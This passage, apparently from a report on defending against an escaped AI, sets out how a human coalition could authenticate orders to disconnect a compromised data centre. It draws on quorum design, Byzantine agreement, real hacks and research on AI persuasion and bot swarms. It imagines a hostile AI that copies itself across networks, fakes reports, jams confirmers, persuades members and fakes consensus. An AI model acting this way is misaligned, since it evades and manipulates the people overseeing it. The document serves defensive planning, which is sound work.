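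Confirmers can fail together even if they share no equipment. Suppose the adversary has a 5% chance of deceiving each confirmer on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day a more convincing story raises the chance to 55%. The average chance is 10%, but a spoofed order passes a quorum of three out of five about 6% of the time. That is seven times as often as if each confirmer had an independent 10% chance of being deceived, because most of the successes fall on the days when the adversary has the more convincing story.

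### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large amount of ether, a digital currency, in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of six signers had to approve. The signers viewed each proposed transfer on a web page run by another company, Safe, then approved it with their own keys.

On 4 February 2025, a Safe developer downloaded a project that contained malware, probably because somebody had tricked them. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers then stole temporary login credentials that got them past Safe's other security checks and let them alter the code behind the web page.

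According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the altered code let the page work normally for Safe's other customers. But when a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of it, sent a different transaction to be signed, and then put the original details back. The next signer therefore probably saw the expected transfer.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's accounts, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Zhou signed last. In his account, given in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the address on the screen was correct, and he didn't check the data on his hardware device. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The thieves took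 about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

In the Bybit theft, compromising one Safe developer's computer was enough to defeat all three signers. The security firm Sygnia found that the malicious code came from Safe, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* adds that Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had reasonably suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices, since a quorum is supposed to force an attacker to do this.

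The signers' hardware devices could have revealed the switch, but people couldn't read much of the data. The most important difference was in one field, which had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had knowingly approved a transaction with a 1 in that field before. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that allows only a few kinds of transfer and can describe each one in plain words. They also suggest having a separate service check every transaction against fixed rules. Bybit did have automated monitoring, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that it probably didn't cover a change to Safe's web page.

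Coalition members can easily read an order such as "disconnect site 7 at 06:00", which gives them an advantage over Bybit. Each confirmer should read the order on their own offline device. At least one confirmer should also have a separate source of information about site 7, such as a colleague who can walk through the building. The confirmers should give site 7 their answers before discussing the order with one another, and never on a shared call like the one in the Hong Kong fraud.

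### Getting every site to do the same thing

Even if site 4 correctly accepts an order as genuine, other sites may do something different. If six sites cut their links to site 7 and five keep theirs open, an adversary running at site 7 can escape through the five. A disloyal or hacked coordinator could cause this split by giving sites different orders.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses a situation in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants need a procedure that ensures they all do the same thing and, if the commander is loyal, that they do what the commander ordered.

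No procedure can guarantee this for three parties if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose the coordinator phones sites 4 and 8 to tell them whether to cut or keep their links to site 7, and the two sites then compare notes. Consider two cases:

1. The coordinator is loyal and tells both sites to cut. Site 8 is the traitor and tells site 4, "I was told to keep the link."
2. The coordinator is the traitor and tells site 4 to cut and site 8 to keep. Site 8 truthfully tells site 4, "I was told to keep the link."

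Site 4 hears exactly the same thing in both cases. In the first it has to cut the link, because the coordinator is loyal. It can't tell the cases apart, so it also cuts the link in the second. By the same reasoning, site 8 has to follow what the coordinator told it, so in the second case it keeps its link. Two loyal sites have now done opposite things. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often go wrong in their field, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof from 1980.)

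Adding site 9 solves the problem. Each of the three sites tells the other two what it heard from the coordinator, then follows the majority of the three reports. If the coordinator is loyal and one site lies, each loyal site has two true reports and one false one, so it follows the true order. If the coordinator is the traitor, all three sites are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

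In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 parties when messages are unsigned. To see why, suppose six parties could cope with two traitors. Three people could then each play two of the six parts, and one traitor among them would control only two parts. The procedure would therefore work for three people with one traitor, which is impossible. A coalition of 12 sites can cope with three traitors but would need a thirteenth site to cope with a fourth.

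Signatures remove this limit, so the loyal parties can reach agreement however many traitors there are. If the coordinator is loyal, site 8 can't produce a signed order to keep the link, because the coordinator never signed one. If the coordinator signs both orders, sites 4 and 8 forward them to each other and see that the coordinator is the traitor. Both sites then follow a default they agreed on beforehand.

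They may need up to f + 1 rounds of messages, though. Suppose the coordinator and site 9 are both traitors. In the first round, the coordinator sends a signed "cut" to sites 4 and 8 and a signed "keep" to site 9. In the second, site 9 adds its signature to "keep" and sends it only to site 4. If everyone stopped there, site 4 would have two conflicting orders and site 8 would have one. In the third round, site 4 passes "keep" on to site 8. The traitors can't show a new order to only one loyal site in the third round, because sites then accept an order only if it has three signatures. One of the three must belong to a loyal party, who would already have sent the order to everyone. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds.

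Each round has to last at least as long as the slowest message takes to arrive, plus the largest difference between two sites' clocks. If messages can take four minutes and clocks can differ by one, a round lasts five minutes. A coalition preparing for three traitors needs four rounds, or 20 minutes. The basic method can take up to 7,920 messages among 12 sites, so software would have to handle them. An adversary can still prevent agreement if it can delay loyal sites' messages for longer than the procedure allows.

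The procedure doesn't ensure that the order is correct. If a loyal coordinator believes a false report that site 7 is infected, all the loyal sites will disconnect site 7. Lamport and colleagues raise the same problem for computers that read a faulty sensor, and recommend using several sensors.

### Matching the quorum to the order

The right quorum depends on how much harm would come from following a fake order and from rejecting a real one. The next table assumes that half of all orders are fake and that there is a 2% chance of a common-cause compromise. The harm figures are illustrative.

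| Order | Harm from obeying a fake | Harm from missing a genuine order | Best quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a site's outgoing traffic for an hour | 1 | 100 | 1 of 5 |
| Lock a member's account for a day | 1 | 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Disconnect a site that can be reconnected later | 10 | 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Destroy a site's machines | 1,000 | 10 | 4 of 5 |

For orders to disconnect a site, a quorum of three lets through 2.8% of fake orders and blocks 5.8% of genuine ones, so the combined harm is 0.28 + 0.58 = 0.86. The combined harm rises to 1.07 with a quorum of two, which lets through more fake orders, and to 2.8 with a quorum of four, which blocks more genuine ones.

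An adversary can exploit such a scale by claiming that there is no time for the higher quorum. Ashraf (2026) calls this "decision compression" in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*. The attacker shortens the time available for checking and tries to keep every convenient channel busy with the attack. Ashraf hasn't yet tested the model on a collection of cases, but it fits the Hong Kong video call. The coalition should therefore set the quorum by what an order does, never by how urgent the sender says it is. If there is no time to gather the full quorum to disconnect site 7, one confirmer can pause its traffic for an hour while the others respond.

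Waiting longer also allows a stricter quorum. If each confirmer has an 80% chance of answering in the first ten minutes and an independent 80% chance in the next ten, each has a 96% chance of answering within 20. At least four of five will then confirm a genuine order 98.5% of the time, compared with 94% for at least three of five in ten minutes. Leaving aside common causes, the stricter quorum lets through only about a twentieth as many spoofed orders.

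### Approving orders in advance

Confirmers can also approve an order before an emergency. For example, they could meet in person and approve this one: "If two of the three outside monitoring stations report that the AI at site 7 is copying itself to other networks, disconnect the site. This order is valid until 9 March." When the reports arrive, the shift leader can act at once. An adversary could then trigger the order by faking the reports, without having to fool the confirmers, so the stations need separate equipment and have to authenticate their reports as carefully as the coalition authenticates its orders.

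Attackers used approvals obtained in advance to steal about $285 million from Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, on 1 April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how people posing as a trading firm had befriended Drift's staff since the previous autumn. They met staff at conferences, helped fix small problems and deposited over $1 million of their own. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve a major change. The attackers got two of them to sign transactions that seemed routine but, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*, contained hidden permissions. Transactions on the network Drift used normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely.

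Drift had also recently switched its council to a setup with no delay between approval and execution. *Drift Loses $285 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that TRM Labs called this the loss of the "last line of defense". The thieves used the approvals to take control and emptied the accounts within minutes. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours for major changes and a quorum of more than half. Requiring approval from three of five members instead of two would cut the risk about tenfold if the members' errors were independent. They may not have been, because the attackers had spent months winning the trust of people who worked together.

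A coalition can impose a delay of a day or two when it approves a conditional order, although it can't wait a day to disconnect a site under attack. During the delay, every confirmer should receive the order's full text by a separate route and be able to withdraw their approval. Like any signed order, a conditional order also needs a number and an expiry date.

### Deciding what silence means

The coalition also needs a rule for what site 7 does when it can't reach enough confirmers. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default. Site 7 could also have a default, either to keep running or to disconnect if it hears nothing by 05:50. An adversary that knows the rule can jam the confirmers' phones to get the result it wants. If jamming cuts the chance of reaching each confirmer from 80% to 40%, a genuine order gets its three confirmations only 32%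 of the time.

A milder default gives the adversary much less to gain from jamming than either extreme does. If site 7 hears nothing, it could limit its traffic to a few essential connections and send somebody by car to the nearest site. This slows an adversary running at site 7 without completely cutting the site off if it is healthy. The coalition should also investigate every time the default takes effect, because an adversary may trigger it during a quiet week to see what happens.

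### Making it easier to stop than to start

On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones and broadcasters across the state. The warning told people to seek shelter and stated that it was not a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee that the recording used in the drill contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The day supervisor hadn't realised the drill would take place during that shift and wasn't in the room.

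The agency allowed one person to send such an alert. Nobody else on duty thought the attack was real, so McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the mistake. Getting that approval would have added little delay to a real warning. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the message on within seconds, and the system did not allow the phone companies to question it.

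The US military quickly established that there was no missile, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. But the agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. McGinnis later recommended that agencies prepare such a procedure and send corrections over the same systems as the original alert.

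A coalition can prepare the cancellation when it prepares the order, and let any one confirmer stop an order that takes three to start. With the original figures, this veto also reduces the chance that a spoofed order succeeds from 0.9% to 0.04%, not counting common-cause compromises. To get past a quorum of three, the adversary would have to fake three approvals, and site 7 would have to reach none of the other confirmers, any of whom would object.

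The adversary can fake an objection too. If it has a 10% chance of imitating each of the five confirmers, it has a 41% chance of imitating at least one, which would be enough to block a genuine order if a single objection could do so. A single objection should therefore only delay the order by, say, 15 minutes, while somebody checks with the objector in person. Each confirmer should be able to object only once per order, which limits the total delay to 75 minutes. Cancelling the order should take three people.

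This arrangement assumes that wrongly leaving site 7 connected would do less harm than wrongly disconnecting it. But if the adversary is already running there, keeping the site online does the damage, and the coalition needs to disconnect it quickly. The coalition should decide in advance which mistake would be worse at each site. At a data centre whose machines could help the adversary spread, one confirmer might be allowed to disconnect the site for an hour, with three needed to reconnect it early. Disconnecting a hospital or power station could kill people, so that should require three confirmers.

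## Verified members who are no longer loyal

Authentication confirms who approved an order, but it doesn't establish their motives. Suppose enough confirmers sign the order to disconnect site 7, all on clean devices and each with a colleague sitting beside them. The order passes every check, but it could still serve the adversary if an AI system has spent the past month convincing those confirmers that the coalition is wrong.

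A genuine member can end up working for the adversary in several ways, and they call for different remedies:

| What happened to the member | Do they have something to hide? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| An argument convinced them that the adversary is right | Only once they decide to act on it | Talking over doubts with colleagues early |
| Somebody fed them false information | No | A separate source for the same facts |
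| The adversary pays or blackmails them | Yes | Help, without punishment, for members who report an approach |
| They joined as an agent | Yes, from the start | Checking their past, and giving newcomers little access |

Even a perfect lie detector would miss the member who passes on false information, because that member believes it. (A coerced member who wants to warn the others can send a duress signal. The problem here is members who don't want to, or don't know that there is anything to warn about.)

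### Operation Trust

The Soviet secret police, the Cheka (renamed the GPU in 1922), used all four methods against its opponents in the 1920s. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had won the Russian civil war, but more than a million anti-communists had gone abroad with much of their military structure intact. The Cheka decided to offer them an underground movement inside Russia that it secretly controlled. Roth (2025) tells the story in *The Trust* and warns that no two accounts agree.

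The movement's envoy, Alexander Yakushev, was a real monarchist. He had been a senior official under the tsar and worked for the Bolsheviks though he openly disliked them. Wraga (1950), who had run the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, recounts in *The 'Trust' the History of a Soviet Provocation Operation* how the Cheka turned him. On a private visit to Tallinn in late 1921, Yakushev talked politics with a fellow monarchist, who described the conversation in a letter sent by ordinary post to an émigré leader in Berlin. The letter left out Yakushev's name, but its contents identified him. The Cheka arrested him, and a tribunal sentenced him to death.

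Yakushev waited for months in a cell with Eduard Opperput, who talked for hours about being tortured but concealed that he worked for the Cheka. Then an interrogator suggested that a patriot might oppose the Bolsheviks, but not alongside émigrés who depended on foreign powers. By then Yakushev hated the émigrés, whose carelessness had put him in prison, and he agreed to everything.

Yakushev became "foreign minister" of the Monarchist Association of Central Russia, which its members called "the Trust" because they wrote to each other in business code. Its chairman was a well-known tsarist general, Andrei Zayonchkovski, who accepted the post because the GPU threatened to execute his daughter. In November 1922 Yakushev told monarchist leaders in Germany that the Trust was quietly taking over the Soviet state from within. He said terrorism or a foreign invasion would only unite Russians behind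 the Bolsheviks, so the émigrés should leave the work to the Trust.

The monarchists believed him. A few days later he met three representatives of General Pyotr Wrangel, the most influential émigré commander. One doubted that such a network could survive in a country full of secret police, and another thought the story sounded too well rehearsed. The third, the journalist Vasily Shulgin, was convinced. Wrangel himself never met anyone from the Trust.

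In August 1923 Yakushev visited the monarchists' figurehead, Grand Duke Nikolai, in Paris. He brought General Potapov, whom the grand duke had known before the revolution. Meeting an old acquaintance in person is about the strongest identity check there is, and here it made the deception more convincing.

The GPU invented a different group for Boris Savinkov, a revolutionary who had fought the tsar and would never have joined monarchists. Savinkov was suspicious, but he crossed into Russia in August 1924, and the GPU arrested him almost at once. An émigré representative in Helsinki named Bunakov also had doubts, until Yakushev kept a promise to get Bunakov's brother out of Russia, which was easy because the GPU guarded the border. A month later, in September 1925, the British agent Sidney Reilly left Helsinki for Russia, expecting to stay two days, and never returned. That winter Shulgin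 toured the country under the Trust's care, looking for his missing son. He wrote a book about the national revival he thought he had seen, and the Trust edited it before publication.

In April 1927 Opperput fled to Finland and revealed that the GPU had controlled the Trust from the start. The émigré groups then turned on one another. Nobody has established whether he really defected or the GPU sent him to end the operation as damagingly as possible. Maria Shults, who had worked for the Trust without knowing what it was, believed him and took him on a mission to attack the GPU in Moscow. The Soviet news agency announced that the whole team had been caught and executed, but a year later Opperput was reportedly working as a Soviet agent in China.

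The historian Richard Spence argues that Soviet writers later inflated the Trust's success and that many émigrés never believed in it. Roth accepts that the legend is exaggerated but replies that the deception didn't have to fool everyone, since Savinkov and Reilly had doubts and were still caught. Doubt is of little use to a coalition unless its members have a rule for acting on it. Jamestown Foundation's *The Trust Lives* argues that Moscow takes a similar approach to Russian exiles today.

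### How far AI can shift opinions

An AI system can influence people's beliefs without imprisoning them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another person or the language model GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them, although the effect wasn't statistically significant on topics where opinions were strongest.

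The article concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. GPT-4 had not been significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it.

A much larger set of experiments also suggests that personal data adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence helped most. They estimated that the best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, though about 30% of the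 AI's claims would be inaccurate. They also made a small open model as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o by training a second model to choose its replies. An escaped AI with little computing power could probably do something similar.

So a coalition that protects its members' personal data makes them harder to impersonate, but not much harder to persuade.

By 2026, AI was outperforming the best human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set language models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while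 a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt a speaker had made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of the speaker's claims were false.

These results suggest that a member should not argue with an unknown party by text message, where the AI can use its speed. A spoken conversation would slow the AI down, but the experiments didn't test this.

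Most of the effect fades. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Over shorter periods it may hold up better. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to make people judge wrongdoing more leniently, such as a manager's promotion of an incompetent relative. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the average rating among 47 participants fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they had probably not noticed its purpose. But the experiment was small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. (The researchers report that their control analyses ruled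 this out.)

### From a changed opinion to betrayal

The participants in these experiments changed their answers to questions in which most had little at stake. They lost nothing by doing so and betrayed no one. A coalition member who has switched sides, however, has to deceive colleagues, perhaps for months, and may put lives at risk.

Evidence about actions is thinner. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing took little more than a name and an email address. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An adversary would therefore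 do well to look for members who already have doubts and persuade them to act. It can find these members if it can read the coalition's messages.

The adversary may not need anyone to change sides, though. A loyal shift leader might refuse to disconnect site 7 because an AI has convinced them that a hospital depends on it. Changing a member's belief about one fact is much closer to what the experiments measured than getting them to betray the coalition. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. An AI system that a member consults every day has far more time to persuade them, and persuading one of the 300 members may be enough.

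Warnings make an AI less persuasive only if they say what it is trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points without a warning and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that it was an AI, which nearly everybody had realised anyway. When the warning also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot favoured the opposing party cut its persuasiveness by 28%. By contrast, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's persuasiveness did not depend on which country people thought it came from.

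A coalition should tell its members what the adversary probably wants them to believe, for example that site 7 is too important to disconnect. The coalition has to guess, because a hostile AI won't reveal its instructions. A wrong guess could make members suspicious of true information.

### Supporters who don't exist

A coalition that meets every applicant in person can keep invented people off its membership list. But members also read professional forums and group chats, where people usually don't meet in person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal and vary their tone so that they seem unrelated. These accounts could join a community, take part for months and then make it look as if most people there agreed on something.

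Suppose ten engineers on a forum for data-centre staff write that site 7 is clean. A shift leader thought the chances were even before reading the posts, and trusts each engineer to be right 60% of the time. If the ten judged independently, the shift leader should now be 98% sure that the site is clean. If they all copied one honest engineer, the shift leader should be only 60% sure. If one hostile program wrote all ten posts, they are no evidence, and the shift leader should stay at 50%.

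In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents play a 40-round game in which randomly paired players described an abstract shape until the group settled on common wording. When a third of the players were AI agents, they supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When three quarters were AI agents, their way of seeing the shape took over completely. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually accepted it as it became the norm.

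People would probably give in less easily in a real dispute, because they care much more about whether to shut down a data centre than about how to describe a shape. The more worrying result for a coalition is that groups' final descriptions agreed 23% less when agents replaced a third of the players than when all the players were human. An adversary that wants to keep site 7 running can succeed just by preventing the coalition from reaching a decision.

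Much of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is projection, and they cite evidence that earlier campaigns achieved little. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes such campaigns much cheaper and more adaptable, but their posts still have to reach people who aren't already convinced.

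### Testing everybody's loyalty

A coalition that suspects some of its members might want to test them all. Suppose the adversary has turned 10 of its 1,000 members, and the test catches 90% of turned members but wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. It would flag 9 of the 10 turned members and about 50 of the 990 loyal ones, so about 85% of accusations based on the test would be wrong.

If the 59 took a second test of the same quality, and the two tests' errors were independent, about eight guilty people and two or three innocent ones would fail again. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a loyal member who failed through nervousness will be more nervous the second time.

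Real tests are less accurate than this one. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical lie-detector screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994.

Testing where information goes may be more useful. The coalition could give each member a slightly different version of a harmless plan and watch which version the adversary acts on. Ten details with two variants each produce 1,024 versions, enough for 1,000 members. However, the result may point to a loyal member whose phone is infected, and an adversary that obtains two versions will recognise the trap. Members who compare their copies will also learn that the coalition has lied to them.

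Whichever method it uses, the coalition should respond to a flag with something mild and reversible, such as taking the member off key duties for a week while a colleague looks into it.

### The damage that suspicion does

The CIA's best-known mole hunt began after a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected in 1961 and warned of a Soviet agent inside the agency. He thought the agent's name began with K. James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, and his staff spent years investigating dozens of officers without finding a mole. Peter Karlow, an innocent officer whose name fit the clue, lost his career. The agency also locked up a later defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years because it suspected he was a plant, but eventually concluded he was genuine. In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate officers harmed by the hunt.

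An adversary could start a hunt like this with one forged message. It could also admit to a real deception, as Opperput did, and let the members draw their own conclusions about one another. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome exposure for this reason, and that falsely accusing real people of being bots can discredit them.

Fakes also help the guilty, because once everybody knows that recordings can be forged, a person caught by a real one can call it a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Suppose 1% of members have been turned, and genuine recordings surface of half of them talking secretly with the adversary. If the adversary has forged such recordings of 1% of loyal members, a member who appears in one has a 34% chance of being guilty. If it has forged them of 10% of loyal members, the chance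 drops to 5%, and the genuine recordings are nearly useless as evidence.

In survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians kept more support after a real scandal if they called the story misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. It may start to work against video as people get used to faked footage.

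A disloyal member can also use the risk of forgery as an excuse for ignoring orders. A site leader who secretly wants to keep the link to site 7 can ignore a genuine order to cut it and say the next day that the order looked fake. Digital signatures make this excuse harder to use, though the leader can still claim that somebody stole the coordinator's key. The coalition can require anyone who doubts an order that has passed every check to report the doubt immediately and have somebody confirm the order by another route, which reduces the delay a disloyal leader can cause from a day to a few minutes.

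### Limiting what one member can learn or do

Since a coalition can't reliably find its turned members, it has to limit the harm they can do. A quorum limits which orders they can force through. Compartmentation, telling each member only what their task requires, limits what they can reveal. A turned shift leader at site 4 who knows only that site's part of a plan can't warn the adversary what is planned at the other eleven.

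Rotating roles makes it harder for an adversary to target the people who confirm orders, but it protects better against false orders than against leaks. If the same five people always confirm orders, the adversary can spend months trying to turn them. Suppose the coalition instead trains 60 members and draws five by lot for each order, and the adversary has turned three of the 60. The chance that all three are drawn, and can approve a false order together, is about one in 3,400. But the chance that at least one is drawn and learns of the order in advance is 23%, and over ten orders it rises to 93%.

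Members can also judge an order by its content. Whatever news he brought, Yakushev advised the émigrés to do nothing, which is what the Bolsheviks needed. Shift leaders can ask what the adversary would gain if the reason given for an order were false. They can't reject every order that might suit the adversary, because loyal leaders may have their own reasons for giving it, as Wrangel did for favouring patience. If they weigh each order on its merits, they invite an argument with a system that argues better than world champion debaters. It is safer to decide beforehand which facts must accompany a dangerous order and have each site check them for itself.

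### What compartments hide

The main objection to compartments is that they also stop members from noticing that somebody is manipulating them. An adversary can tell site 4 that site 8 is infected and tell site 8 the opposite, and neither will find out if they never talk. Suppose it tells each of the 12 site leaders a different false story, and any two stories have a 10% chance of containing a contradiction that the leaders would spot. If all 12 compare what they have heard, there are 66 pairs of stories, and they are almost certain to find a contradiction. If the coalition divides them into four groups of three that don't talk to one another, there are only 12 pairs, and the chance falls to 72%. If nobody talks, it is zero. (The pairs aren't really independent, so these figures are only rough.)

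Discussing doubts doesn't always help. Shulgin went to Russia despite Wrangel's warning, and Wrangel's deputy made an agreement with the Trust despite the doubts of Wrangel's staff. Discussion can also lead a group into a mistake, especially if a turned member takes part. Still, people who discuss their doubts face to face hear objections at human speed, from colleagues who know them well enough to notice a sudden change of mind.

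A coalition can limit each plan to the members who need it and still be open with all members about attempts to influence them. The staff at site 7 need to know that somebody called site 4 last week with the same story about a hospital, but not when site 4 will disconnect a link.
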